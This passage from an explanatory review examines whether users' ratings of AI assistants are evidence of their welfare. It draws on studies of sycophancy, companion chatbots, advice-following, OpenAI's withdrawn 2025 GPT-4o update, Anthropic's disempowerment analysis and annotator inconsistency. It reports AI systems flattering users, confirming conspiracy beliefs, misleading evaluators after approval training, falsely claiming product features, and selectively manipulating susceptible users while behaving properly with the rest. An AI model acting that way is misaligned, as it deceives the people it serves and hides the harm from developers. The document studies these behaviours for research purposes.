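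They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being the writer of one of four such posts and read a reply that either backed them or sided with the forum. In the third, participants chose a real quarrel from their past and discussed it with a chatbot over eight exchanges. The published version adds one experiment to the two in the 2025 preprint. In the added experiment, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI system.

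The table shows how much higher or lower participants' ratings were, on seven-point scales, after sycophantic replies than after critical ones.

| | Imagined quarrel (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, with a "human" or "AI" adviser (801) | Own quarrel, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
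| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants thus rated the replies that made them less willing to apologise higher. The effects were smaller when people discussed their own quarrels, probably because they already knew a lot about them and had formed a view. Participants with imagined quarrels also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one.

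A false belief is again part of the explanation. Participants often described the sycophantic model as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and in one experiment the replies had a stronger effect on those who thought their adviser was more objective. The replies can also distort a preference by leaving things out, as the alarm salesman did. Sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or consider that person's point of view. Participants who believed that an AI system had written the reply trusted it less, but it influenced their judgement of the quarrel just as much.

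Willingness to repair a relationship is primarily a moral standard rather than a measure of welfare. Someone whom a chatbot talks out of apologising may feel fine, and most of the harm may fall on the friend who never receives the apology. On an objective-list theory that includes friendship, the user has lost something too. A hedonist would want to know how the user felt a month later, which the researchers did not measure. No vote established who was in the wrong in the 800 real quarrels, and a person whose partner treats them badly may do better not to apologise. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that people can approve of responses that make them less considerate, but weaker evidence that they approve of responses that are bad for them, because that depends on whether making up would have been good for them.

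Cheng and colleagues compared flattering replies with critical ones, so the criticism may have made people more contrite than they would otherwise have been. They say they had no neutral baseline, partly because participants often read neutral replies as endorsement.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, built a neutral assistant by stripping any language that affirmed the user from a model's replies. In an experiment with 1,099 people, those who discussed a conflict with the sycophantic assistant did not blame the other person more than those who used the neutral one, and were no worse at taking the other person's perspective. The experiment measured different outcomes from those in Cheng and colleagues' work, and each person had only one conversation, but the result suggests that some of the effect Cheng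 and colleagues found came from criticism rather than flattery.

### Why people chose the assistant that agreed with them

Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 participants each describe a personal problem and discuss it briefly with three assistants, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, without knowing which was which. When asked which they would most like to continue talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the one third expected by chance.

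People who chose the sycophantic assistant were much more likely than the others to explain their choice by saying that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. So the choice was good evidence of which conversation felt best. A developer who took it as evidence of which advice was best would misread it, much as an economist who didn't know about Jill's promise would misread her glass of water. The people choosing made no mistake that more information would correct.

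To see what happens when people get the assistant they like, the researchers assigned 1,364 Americans to one of the three assistants or to a group with no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks. The researchers picked topics on which people often consider doing something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because uncritical support could do harm there.

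Each week, people found the sycophantic assistant more understanding and helpful than the neutral one, and felt better after talking to it. But over the three weeks, its users reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions (5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral assistant), though they spent no less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues think the sycophantic assistant raised the standard by which users judged their friends, because its users came to feel almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives.

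The difference is small, and the researchers had preregistered the measure as exploratory. The assistants did not differ in their effect on people's general mood. If only mood matters, the sycophantic assistant did no harm and gave its users some pleasant conversations. On a theory that counts how people judge their relationships, its users were slightly worse off. On an objective-list theory, it matters whether the friendships themselves got worse, and three weeks is too short to tell.

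A choice made after a few minutes with each assistant cannot reflect any of this. Like the car buyer who has never driven with a reversing camera, the participants lacked relevant experience, but in their case it was experience of a gradual drawback rather than a benefit.

### Wanting a companion more and liking it less

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish *liking* an activity (finding it pleasant) from *wanting* it (feeling an urge to continue). The two usually go together, but a smoker can want cigarettes more and more while enjoying them less. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this can happen with a chatbot that behaves like a friend.

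The researchers varied the chatbot's friendliness with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in one direction. With one copy of the vector added, the model joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and showed an interest in the user. With one copy subtracted, it was cold and formal. The researchers assigned 2,028 British adults to versions between these extremes, and each talked with the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation and returned a month later for a final survey.

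In the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points, partly because people tired of the friendly versions and partly because they came to like the cold ones more. A developer who compared the versions only in the first session would have overestimated the lasting difference in appeal almost threefold.

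Attachment did not fade in the same way. Users of the friendly versions rated their sadness 6 points higher out of 100 when each week's conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. They also became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, though they felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed. Four weeks of conversations had no discernible benefit for people's psychological and social health.

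Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that growing attachment and fading excitement are normal in a good friendship. They are more worried here because the feeling of mutual understanding also faded and people's health did not improve. They suspect that the evidence is distorted because the product creates the demand that its makers then take as a sign of its value. They measured wanting and liking separately, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues assumed a similar gap in their model of a platform.

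Theories of welfare differ on this case. By the end, the people who wanted more AI companionship had a month's experience of it, so an informed-preference theorist has some reason to respect their wish, as with the Facebook users after their month away. A hedonist would look at the falling enjoyment and the sadness at the end. For an objective-list theorist, the result depends on whether a chatbot's company can count as friendship.

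Participants' ratings of how helpful each conversation was fitted the health results much better than their ratings of charm did. Friendly versions had no advantage in helpfulness on the first day or the last (0.2 points, well within chance). People liked moderately friendly versions best, and excessive friendliness put them off. But the moderately friendly versions also produced the strongest attachment, so a developer who chose the best-liked setting would have chosen the one that people grew most attached to.

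### Advice that people followed

Following advice is a stronger sign of approval than a high rating, because it requires effort or sacrifice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 British adults by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The researchers assigned most participants to talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. A comparison group talked to the same model about hobbies.

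Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group, who were asked about whatever advice came up. People were about as willing to follow serious recommendations as trivial ones. Among those who had called their problem very severe, 62% followed the advice.

The researchers measured welfare with a score that combined ten questionnaires on mood, anxiety, life satisfaction and similar topics. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies. By the follow-up, this difference had disappeared. People who followed advice improved more than people who did not, but this was equally true in both groups. Those who followed advice may have been more willing to change something in their lives, or more eager to give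 the researchers good news.

No single defeater accounts for this result. Most participants presumably cared about their own health and careers, and the advice was rarely bad. A review found that only 0.09% of the model's messages were potentially harmful, and a filter had stopped those from reaching anyone. Three-quarters of people acted on the advice without ending up measurably better off than people who had a pleasant chat. The trial does not show that the chat or the advice was worthless, because every group had a chatbot.

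Another standard of welfare might have found a benefit. Someone who followed advice to book a bowel screening could have gained years of life without feeling any happier three weeks later, and a job application may take months to succeed. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, stress that discomfort can be part of a good life, as when an athlete strains to set a personal record. They cite the Aristotelian tradition, which identifies well-being with flourishing over a lifetime rather than with pleasant states. On that view, the dip in mood after discussing a problem might even be a good sign. But a researcher who says so needs support from some later outcome, because otherwise any result would count as a success.

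### Where approval and benefit agreed

In one comparison from the same trial, people's behaviour correctly indicated which version of GPT-4o was better for them. Some participants talked to a version that had their personal details and answers to earlier questions. They followed its advice slightly more often than others who had discussed a problem (77.7% against 73.6%), and they also scored slightly higher on the combined measure at the follow-up. However, they were no better off than the hobby group, and the researchers think the details mostly reduced the effect of discussing something painful.

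Expert judgement and approval can also agree. *When AI Gives Advice*, a paper from December 2025, reports two studies in which a total of 210 experts compared the top-voted advice on Reddit with advice from AI models. The experts ranked the models' advice higher for effectiveness, warmth and how willing they would be to seek such advice again. If expert judgement stands in for welfare, approval was good evidence here. But the experts' judgement is a less independent check than a student's repaired program, because nobody followed the advice to see what happened, and the same people judged both effectiveness and approval. An expert who liked a reply may also have overrated its effectiveness.

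In another experiment, people adopted an AI system's moral advice less often when its justifications were poor. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) cite this in *Tailored to you* as evidence that people do not follow AI advice blindly. In their own trial at Google DeepMind, 992 people spent five days discussing relationships with a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, one that knew their answers to a survey, or one that knew nothing about them. Repeated use affected how useful, competent and close people found the chatbot more than personalisation did. A rating from someone's first day is therefore not quite the same kind of evidence as one from their fifth, even if the chatbot has not changed.

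Asking users how helpful an assistant is does not always separate benefit from charm. It did for Kirk and colleagues, but Ibrahim and colleagues' participants found the sycophantic assistant more helpful. One explanation is that users can tell warmth from usefulness but find it much harder to discount agreement, because people who believe they are right naturally think that an adviser who agrees with them has judged well. Bo's students were in the same position as Ibrahim's participants.

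### Training on approval

In all these experiments, researchers set the assistant's manner and observed how people reacted. Developers also train systems on people's reactions, partly because, as Anderson and colleagues point out, ratings arrive immediately and in large numbers, while effects on a person's life come weeks later and are hard to trace to any one answer. Two experiments from 2024 examined the effects of such training.

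*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method of training models on people's comparisons of outputs. The models answered questions and wrote programs, tasks whose results could be checked. Training on a reward model that predicted human approval raised approval without raising correctness. The models had learned to persuade evaluators even when their output was wrong.

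They also tried the reverse, rewarding a model only when its answers were correct or its programs passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the question-answering task, the training had not improved the explanations, so evaluators often found them unconvincing and marked themselves unsure. Approval was unreliable evidence of correctness, since evaluators approved wrong answers that sounded right and missed real improvements that came with poor explanations.

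In the approval-trained case, the evaluators' preferences are poor evidence of welfare because they rest on a false belief that the system produced. The experiment measured correctness, and on most theories of welfare a person who relies on a wrong answer or a broken program is worse off. The other case is less clear because the answers came with explanations. A reader may have good reason not to act on a correct answer she cannot follow, and if understanding is good in itself, the evaluators' doubts were partly justified.

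Unlike paid evaluators, users don't have the job of finding mistakes. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models directly on ratings from simulated users, such as a thumbs-up after a conversation. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users to get good ratings. When only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

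This manipulation is hard to detect. If 2% of users are susceptible and a developer reads 20 conversations chosen at random, there is a 67% chance that none of them involves a susceptible user. Average ratings would not reveal the problem either, because the manipulated users are satisfied. Their approval is the weakest evidence of their welfare in the cases where training has raised it most. The users in the experiment were simulated, so it shows what training on ratings can produce, but not how real people would fare. A hedonist might also see some value in a comforting lie, as long as it continued to comfort.

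Later work on newer models has mixed results. Cheng and colleagues found sycophancy in all 11 models they tested, and Ibrahim and colleagues needed their second step because the model's ordinary replies tended towards agreement. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour towards users, and found that scores rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. *When AI Gives Advice* found GPT-5 less sycophantic than the older GPT-4o, although the experts preferred GPT-4o on every other measure. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of training on approval, because developers change many things between models.

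The trials with people also relied on older models. Ibrahim and colleagues ran theirs in early 2026 with a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. The model's age matters less for the effect of flattery on people, since the researchers instructed the model to flatter and a newer model could follow the same instruction. It matters more for how often people encounter flattery in practice, which depends on the models companies release and the signals they use to train them. OpenAI blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for the excessive sycophancy of a GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025.

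## Records of AI systems in use and of the people who rate them

OpenAI has published two accounts of how the GPT-4o update of April 2025 came to flatter people. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* appeared on 29 April, and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* followed on 2 May. They describe a product that 500 million people were using each week, so they can show what happens to users' ratings outside a trial.

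### An update that users liked

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

During training, OpenAI scores its models' answers with several reward signals. Some reflect whether an answer is correct, others whether it is safe or whether users like it. For this update, the company added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

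A small change in the weights given to reward signals can push a model towards flattery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 3 points above the frank one. If the thumbs signal makes up 20% of the total, the frank answer scores 0.2 points higher overall. At 30%, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher, and training pushes the model towards flattery in every similar conversation.

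OpenAI had a reason to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, since a user might press it because the answer solved her problem or because it praised her business plan.

Before the release, OpenAI ran the model through standard test questions and safety checks. It also ran an A/B test, which gave a small number of users the new version and compared their ratings, choices and usage with those of other users. The model generally did well on the test questions, and users seemed to like it. None of the tests that OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. Some of the experienced staff who try out each model by hand reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI chose the users' approval over the staff's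 impressions and released the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

An A/B test normally assigns users at random, so this one was probably good evidence of which version people preferred. But ratings, choices and usage are all signs of approval, so a larger test would not have shown whether the model was sycophantic. The testers' vague unease was better evidence of that because it didn't depend on users' approval. The testers knew the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy.

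By Sunday, after two days of watching how people used the new version, OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block a release over a model's personality or honesty even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction much more heavily. In the second account, OpenAI wrote that it is "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly", which treats ratings as evidence that can mislead.

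OpenAI published no figures for the ratings, did not say how much each change contributed, and did not report measuring how people fared. It judged the update bad for people based on its own standards for the model and the plausible assumption that encouraging people's anger or rash plans often leaves them worse off.

### Claude conversations that users rated highly

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, for harmful patterns. Both named researchers worked at Anthropic. They called a conversation disempowering if it moved the user towards false beliefs, value judgements that were not really her own, or actions that did not fit her values. Anthropic illustrates all three with someone deciding whether to leave a job. Claude might mislead her about which other jobs would suit her, lead her to put salary above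 the creative work she cares about, or draft a cover letter that misrepresents her reasons for applying, which she then sends.

A transcript rarely reveals what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They randomly sampled about 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. A small AI model discarded clearly irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded each from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. To protect users' privacy, the researchers did not read the conversations and relied on model-written summaries of groups of similar ones.

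To check the grades, one person labelled 50 other conversations by hand. The model gave the same grade 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is a loose test, because there are only four levels and a grader that always answered "mild" would pass on everything except "severe".

The researchers studied a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The table compares the share of thumbs-up ratings in the worrying conversations with the average for the whole set.

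| What the conversation might distort | Severe potential, December 2025 sample | Thumbs-up where potential was moderate or severe | Thumbs-up where the harm seemed to have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about the facts | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

Severe cases were rare, but at the same rate, an assistant that had 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development, the most common topic.

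In some of the severe cases, users described technical glitches or remarks at work as signs of a plot against them, and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED". In others, Claude called a partner "toxic" or wrote romantic messages for people to send. Users usually asked for these judgments and messages and rarely objected to them.

#### Ratings after users had acted

Sharma and colleagues looked within single conversations for signs that harm had already happened. They did not follow anyone over time, so the last column of the table cannot establish that people approve of bad advice until they find out what it leads to. For actions, the signs of harm often included regret, as when someone sent a message that Claude had drafted and came back to write "it wasn't me". People who have just expressed regret are likely to give a low rating, so the way the researchers found these conversations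 largely explains their low ratings. The high ratings for distorted beliefs have a similar explanation, since the signs that a user had adopted a false belief included remarks like "you've opened my eyes". The figure for value judgements is weaker still, because the researchers had no confirmed example on which to check the classifier for these cases, and it found none in the December sample.

The individual cases are still informative. When a user regrets sending a message after seeing how his girlfriend reacted, his regret is better evidence about his welfare than the thumbs-up he might have given the draft, because he now knows more. Regret also depends on circumstances, as critics of corrected preferences would point out, but his is based on her actual reaction, which he had probably misjudged. A user who has come to believe that his family is spying on him has had no such correction.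 His approval rests on a false belief that the conversation strengthened, so it may last as long as the belief does.

#### The classifier's idea of welfare

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers would penalise disempowering ones. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit such answers from an assistant, generated 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to select the best. Choosing from more replies barely changed how often the selected reply was disempowering.

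One of these conversations shows how much the results depend on the definition of disempowerment. A user has a report due at five o'clock, is tired, has not eaten by early afternoon, and asks the assistant to "just decide for me". One reply tells her to eat something immediately, take a ten-minute break and then work for 45 minutes. Another also advises her to eat and then return to the report, but reminds her that she knows her situation best and asks which option sounds more doable. The grader classed the first reply as disempowering, but the reward model preferred it, scoring it 0.84 and the second −0.14.

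Many people would agree with the reward model's rating here. The user asked for a decision, the decision was sensible, and she got lunch. The grader counts handing over a choice as a loss, which makes sense on a theory that makes living by one's own judgement a large part of a good life. A hedonist would care about the lunch and the report. An informed-preference theorist might ask whether she would still want to be told what to do after thinking it over, and she might well say yes. Sharma and colleagues allow that high ratings could reflect a robust human desire to defer.

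When users approve of a conversation that the classifier marks down, the classifier may be wrong. This is quite likely in mild cases of users handing decisions over to Claude. It is much less likely when Claude confirms a user's belief that they are the target of a conspiracy, because nearly every theory of welfare implies that such a belief tends to make a life worse.

### Ratings with no preference behind them

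There is little reason to doubt that users in the GPT-4o and Claude cases liked what they got, but it is doubtful whether their preference is evidence of their welfare. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question whether feedback is even evidence of preference. They argue that annotators, the people who rate outputs for training, often have no preference for their answers to express.

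In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when survey respondents answered the same political question months apart, their answers on several issues were only weakly related. Many seemed to have answered without having an opinion. Psychologists later found that people often form a preference only when asked, based on whatever the question brings to mind.

Ghafouri and colleagues place annotators' responses on a spectrum from no opinion to a genuine preference. To locate a response on it, they propose asking for the same rating again later, rewording the item, swapping the order of the options, and checking whether a person's ratings of related items are consistent. An annotator with a genuine preference should pass all of these tests, even if she always takes "helpful" to mean comforting when the developer meant informative. Detecting this misunderstanding requires interviews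 or comparisons between groups of annotators.

They tried the first test on PRISM, a public dataset in which people score chatbots' replies on a 100-point scale. They found 683 pairs of nearly identical items that the same person had scored, and in 136 of them (20%) the two scores differed by at least 15 points. They then sorted by hand the 44 inconsistent pairs in which the prompt, reply and model were exactly the same.

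| Likely explanation | Pairs (of 44) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 25 | One person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions |
| Preference formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
| Mistake in doing the task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the question got 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement got 63 and 85 |

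The table covers only inconsistent pairs, so it does not show how common each explanation is among ratings in general. The sorting also depended on the researchers' judgement, since they put a pair under "no opinion" if they thought nobody could plausibly have a preference about its content. That judgement is convincing for "Hello", but random ratings of greetings matter little to a developer. The preferences that people formed on the spot matter more, because they tended to concern questions of value or taste, where an assistant's manner can affect how someone thinks.

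The rewording test used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored how harmful various requests to an AI system would be. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. When the researchers judged two requests equivalent, the same person's scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. This figure comes from only three pairs of requests, so one unusual pair could change it a lot.

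#### What inconsistent raters do to the total

Random answers distort the results less than answers that share a bias. Suppose 100 people compare answers A and B, and 60 of them have a real preference, 40 for A and 20 for B. If the other 40 pick at random, A wins by about 60 to 40. The reward model will underestimate A's lead but still rank A first. If the 40 with no preference all pick B because it is longer, B wins by 60 to 40. Their choices, like those of the office workers who followed the pension default, are no evidence of which option is better.

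Ghafouri and colleagues report that the less consistent half of the annotators in PluriHarms judged requests to be less harmful than the other half did, by an average of 13.2 points out of 100. The researchers also simulated the small panels that developers typically use. Removing the most inconsistent people from these panels changed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests.

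In the paper's abstract, 13 points is how far the average rating moves when inconsistent annotators are removed, but in its results section it is the gap between the two halves. If the halves are the same size, removing one moves the average by only about 6.6 points. Removing members of a small panel at random would also change some close verdicts, so inconsistency may not account for all of the 18.6%. Annotators who rate almost every alarming request 95 or higher have little room to be inconsistent, which could by itself make the consistent annotators look stricter.

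Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' demographic, political and psychological characteristics explained almost none of the inconsistency in their ratings, so a developer could not solve the problem by recruiting different people. Some of the inconsistent annotators had also passed attention checks. The paper does not show that the consistent annotators are right about harm, and it leaves open whether a reward model trained on their ratings would be better.

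If an annotator scores the same reply 10 and then 100, her scores give no usable evidence about her preference, and so none about anyone's welfare. A flattered user's thumbs-up at least shows that he was pleased. A developer can detect the annotator's inconsistency by asking her to rate the reply again, but asking the flattered user again may not reveal the effect of flattery, because he may sincerely give another thumbs-up the next day.

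### Records compared with experiments

Unlike paid raters, most ordinary users never rate an assistant's responses, which can bias the ratings a company receives. Suppose half of an assistant's 10,000 users are pleased and half are uneasy. If 1 in 20 pleased users gives a thumbs-up and 1 in 100 uneasy users gives a thumbs-down, the company receives 250 thumbs-up and 50 thumbs-down, so 83% of the ratings are positive. The bias could run the other way if annoyed users are more likely to give ratings. Anthropic thinks its rated conversations probably contain too many of both extremes.

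Changes in who rates conversations can also look like changes in the assistant. Among rated Claude conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose during 2025, especially after May. New models came out at about that time, but users may also have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. Or they may have had fewer basic errors to complain about, which would make troubling conversations a larger share of those they rated. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

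Claude's users were not randomly assigned to flattering or frank replies, so the records cannot establish that validation caused the high ratings. Someone who trusts Claude completely may be more likely both to ask it for verdicts on her marriage and to press thumbs-up whatever it replies. The researchers found the same pattern within each topic, so the subject of the conversation is unlikely to explain the ratings, but differences between people still might. Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned who received sycophantic replies in their experiments, and found that agreement raised approval. In the records, validation and high ratings also occur together, though no researcher had instructed the assistant to agree.

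Records are better than experiments for finding rare harms. In the British trial of personal advice, about 2,300 people had one conversation each. At the overall rate in the Claude sample, about two of those conversations would have had severe potential to distort beliefs, too few to study. Experimenters also cannot ethically recruit people in a mental health crisis and assign half of them to a chatbot that confirms their fears.

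Neither the trial nor the Claude study provides much evidence about people who use an assistant for months. Sharma and colleagues saw each conversation in isolation, so they counted a user who acted on bad advice and never mentioned it again as unharmed. For this reason, they think their figures for actual harm (0.048% of conversations for beliefs and 0.018% for actions) are probably too low.

OpenAI and Anthropic also hold the data on their own products and chose which questions to study. Anthropic has acknowledged that researchers outside the AI companies must rely on the companies' published analyses or use public datasets that contain too much casual use. It has since let three outside institutions design and run their own studies of Claude conversations.

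## How AI developers could weight human feedback as evidence

When a company trains an assistant on ratings, a thumbs-up usually counts the same whatever led the user to give it, and training maximizes the predicted rating. A developer who treated ratings as evidence of welfare would aim for answers that serve users well. She cannot directly observe which answers do, so she would use each rating to revise her estimate. How much a rating should change her estimate depends on how much more often people approve of answers that are good for them than of answers that are not.

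### Two approvals and a complaint

In a hypothetical example, a developer initially assumes that any answer is as likely to be bad for the user as good. Users who ask for a spreadsheet formula can test it immediately, and they approve of 90% of good formulas and 10% of bad ones. Out of 1,000 formulas, they approve of 450 of the 500 good ones and 50 of the 500 bad ones, so 90% of the approved formulas are good.

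Another user describes her plan to leave her job and open a café, and the assistant praises it warmly. She can't check this answer, and she enjoys hearing it. Suppose users in her position approve of 55% of good answers and 45% of bad ones. Her approval then raises the probability that the answer was good for her from 50% to only 55%.

Six months later she reports that the advice went badly. Suppose 80% of people who received bad advice would report this, and 20% of people who received good advice would too, because of bad luck. Out of 1,000 answers like hers, users approve of 275 good ones and 225 bad ones. They later report that 55 of those good answers and 180 of those bad answers went badly. The chance that her answer was good is now 55 in 235, or about 23%.

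In practice users may approve of far more than half of all flattering answers, but the strength of approval as evidence depends only on the ratio between their approval rates for good and bad answers. If they approve of 88% of the good ones and 72% of the bad ones, approval again raises the probability that an answer is good from 50% to 55%. A thumbs-down is stronger evidence than a thumbs-up, because users give it to 12% of the good answers and 28% of the bad ones, which lowers the probability from 50% to 30%. The developer should therefore give more weight to a complaint about a flattering answer than to approval of it.

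To use such figures in training, she could replace each recorded choice between two answers with the probability that the chosen answer is better for the user. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 90% probability puts an answer about 2.2 points ahead of the other, and a 55% probability puts it 0.2 points ahead. Further training would then magnify a much smaller lead.

Weighting can also reverse a vote. Suppose ten people compare a frank answer about the café with a flattering one. Seven choose the flattering answer, and each is 55% likely to have picked the better one. The three who choose the frank answer have run cafés, and each is 90% likely to be right. The flattering answer wins a simple vote, but Bayes' rule gives a probability above 99% that the frank answer is better. If the three are only 60% reliable, the flattering answer is slightly more likely to be better, at 55%. Both results assume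 that people make mistakes independently, which is doubtful when all seven read the same flattery.

### What the rater could know

The developer needs a way to estimate these reliability figures. Oliver Daniels-Koch and Rachel Freedman pointed out in *The Expertise Problem* (2022) that a rating's reliability depends on who gives it and how well that person knows the relevant part of the task, whereas standard training methods treat all ratings as coming from one source. For programming or arithmetic, the developer can give raters questions with known answers and count how often raters with a certain background prefer the correct answer.

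Weighting raters by their track record works best on tasks where a developer can check the answers, which is also where she needs it least. If a program comes with tests, for example, she can train on the test results and ignore the ratings. A rater's record on spreadsheets is little reason to trust his opinion of a café. For personal advice, she could instead record whether the rater could check the claims, whether he had tried the advice, and whether he had heard the other side of a quarrel. Each of these is a rough guide to reliability, and she would still have to compare it with later outcomes to know how much weight it deserves.

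### Approval that the assistant produced

A rater may know enough at the start of a conversation but less by the end if the assistant has misled her. To estimate how much of her approval came from the assistant, a developer could randomly assign similar users either to discuss the café plan with the assistant or to read a neutral summary of the same facts. Suppose 85% of the first group approve of the plan, compared with 60% of the second. The assistant's manner accounts for the 25-percentage-point difference, so the developer has a reason to discount approval by about that much.

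Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, offer a more general version of this idea. They treat a user's welfare as an unknown quantity that the system estimates from her behaviour, feedback and language. The system may raise her estimated welfare only within limits, one of which caps how far it moves her preferences from where they would have gone otherwise. Suppose a user's wish for AI companionship would stay at 30 on a 100-point scale without the assistant, but rises to 32, 34, 36 and 38 over four weeks with it. The distances from 30 are 2, 4, 6 and 8, totalling 20. A developer who allows a total of 15 would have to reject this version of the assistant.

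A limit on distance treats teaching and manipulation alike. If the assistant tells the would-be café owner that her lease forbids cooking on the premises, her preferences will change sharply, and the new ones will be better evidence of her welfare. Kanwal and Tran therefore add a separate condition that the assistant must not increase the factual errors on which a user's preferences rest. This condition helps only with matters of fact that somebody can establish.

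They also acknowledge that the path a user would have followed without the assistant is a poor standard when her preferences come from addiction or discrimination, and that leaving it undisturbed could be the more harmful choice. They suggest comparing an educational assistant with a human tutor instead. Their framework has not yet been tested in experiments, and a developer would have to choose the scale, the budget and the comparison.

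### Asking again after the outcome

A developer could wait and ask for a later rating instead of correcting an early one. Immediate ratings depend on what the user expects to happen, so the assistant can raise them by making her too optimistic. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether collecting ratings after the outcome helps.

In their main setting, a chatbot could see the prices and features of three products and a customer could not. The customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. She questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. In one version of the training, the rating came straight after the conversation. In the other, a language model first simulated what happened next, for example that the television turned out not to have 8K. Language models also played the customers and the raters.

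Liang and colleagues scored the benefit to the customer at 0 if she bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked what she needed. If it met her requirement, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid, so paying $500 when $400 would have been enough gave 0.8. Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but pushed the benefit below zero, and the chatbot learned to claim falsely that televisions had 8K. Training with simulated hindsight raised both satisfaction and benefit.

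They then tried both chatbots on 200 people, who gave one rating before learning whether the product met their requirement and another afterwards.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning about the product (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
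| Regret rate, from buyers who chose to return the item | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first row would have thought the two chatbots equally good. For the chatbot trained on hindsight feedback, people's immediate ratings rose and fell with the benefit they received. For the other, Liang and colleagues found no significant relation. Ratings from the same kind of person were informative about one system but not the other, so a developer cannot measure the reliability of approval once and assume it stays the same. Training on ratings changes a chatbot's answers, and may also change how informative later ratings are.

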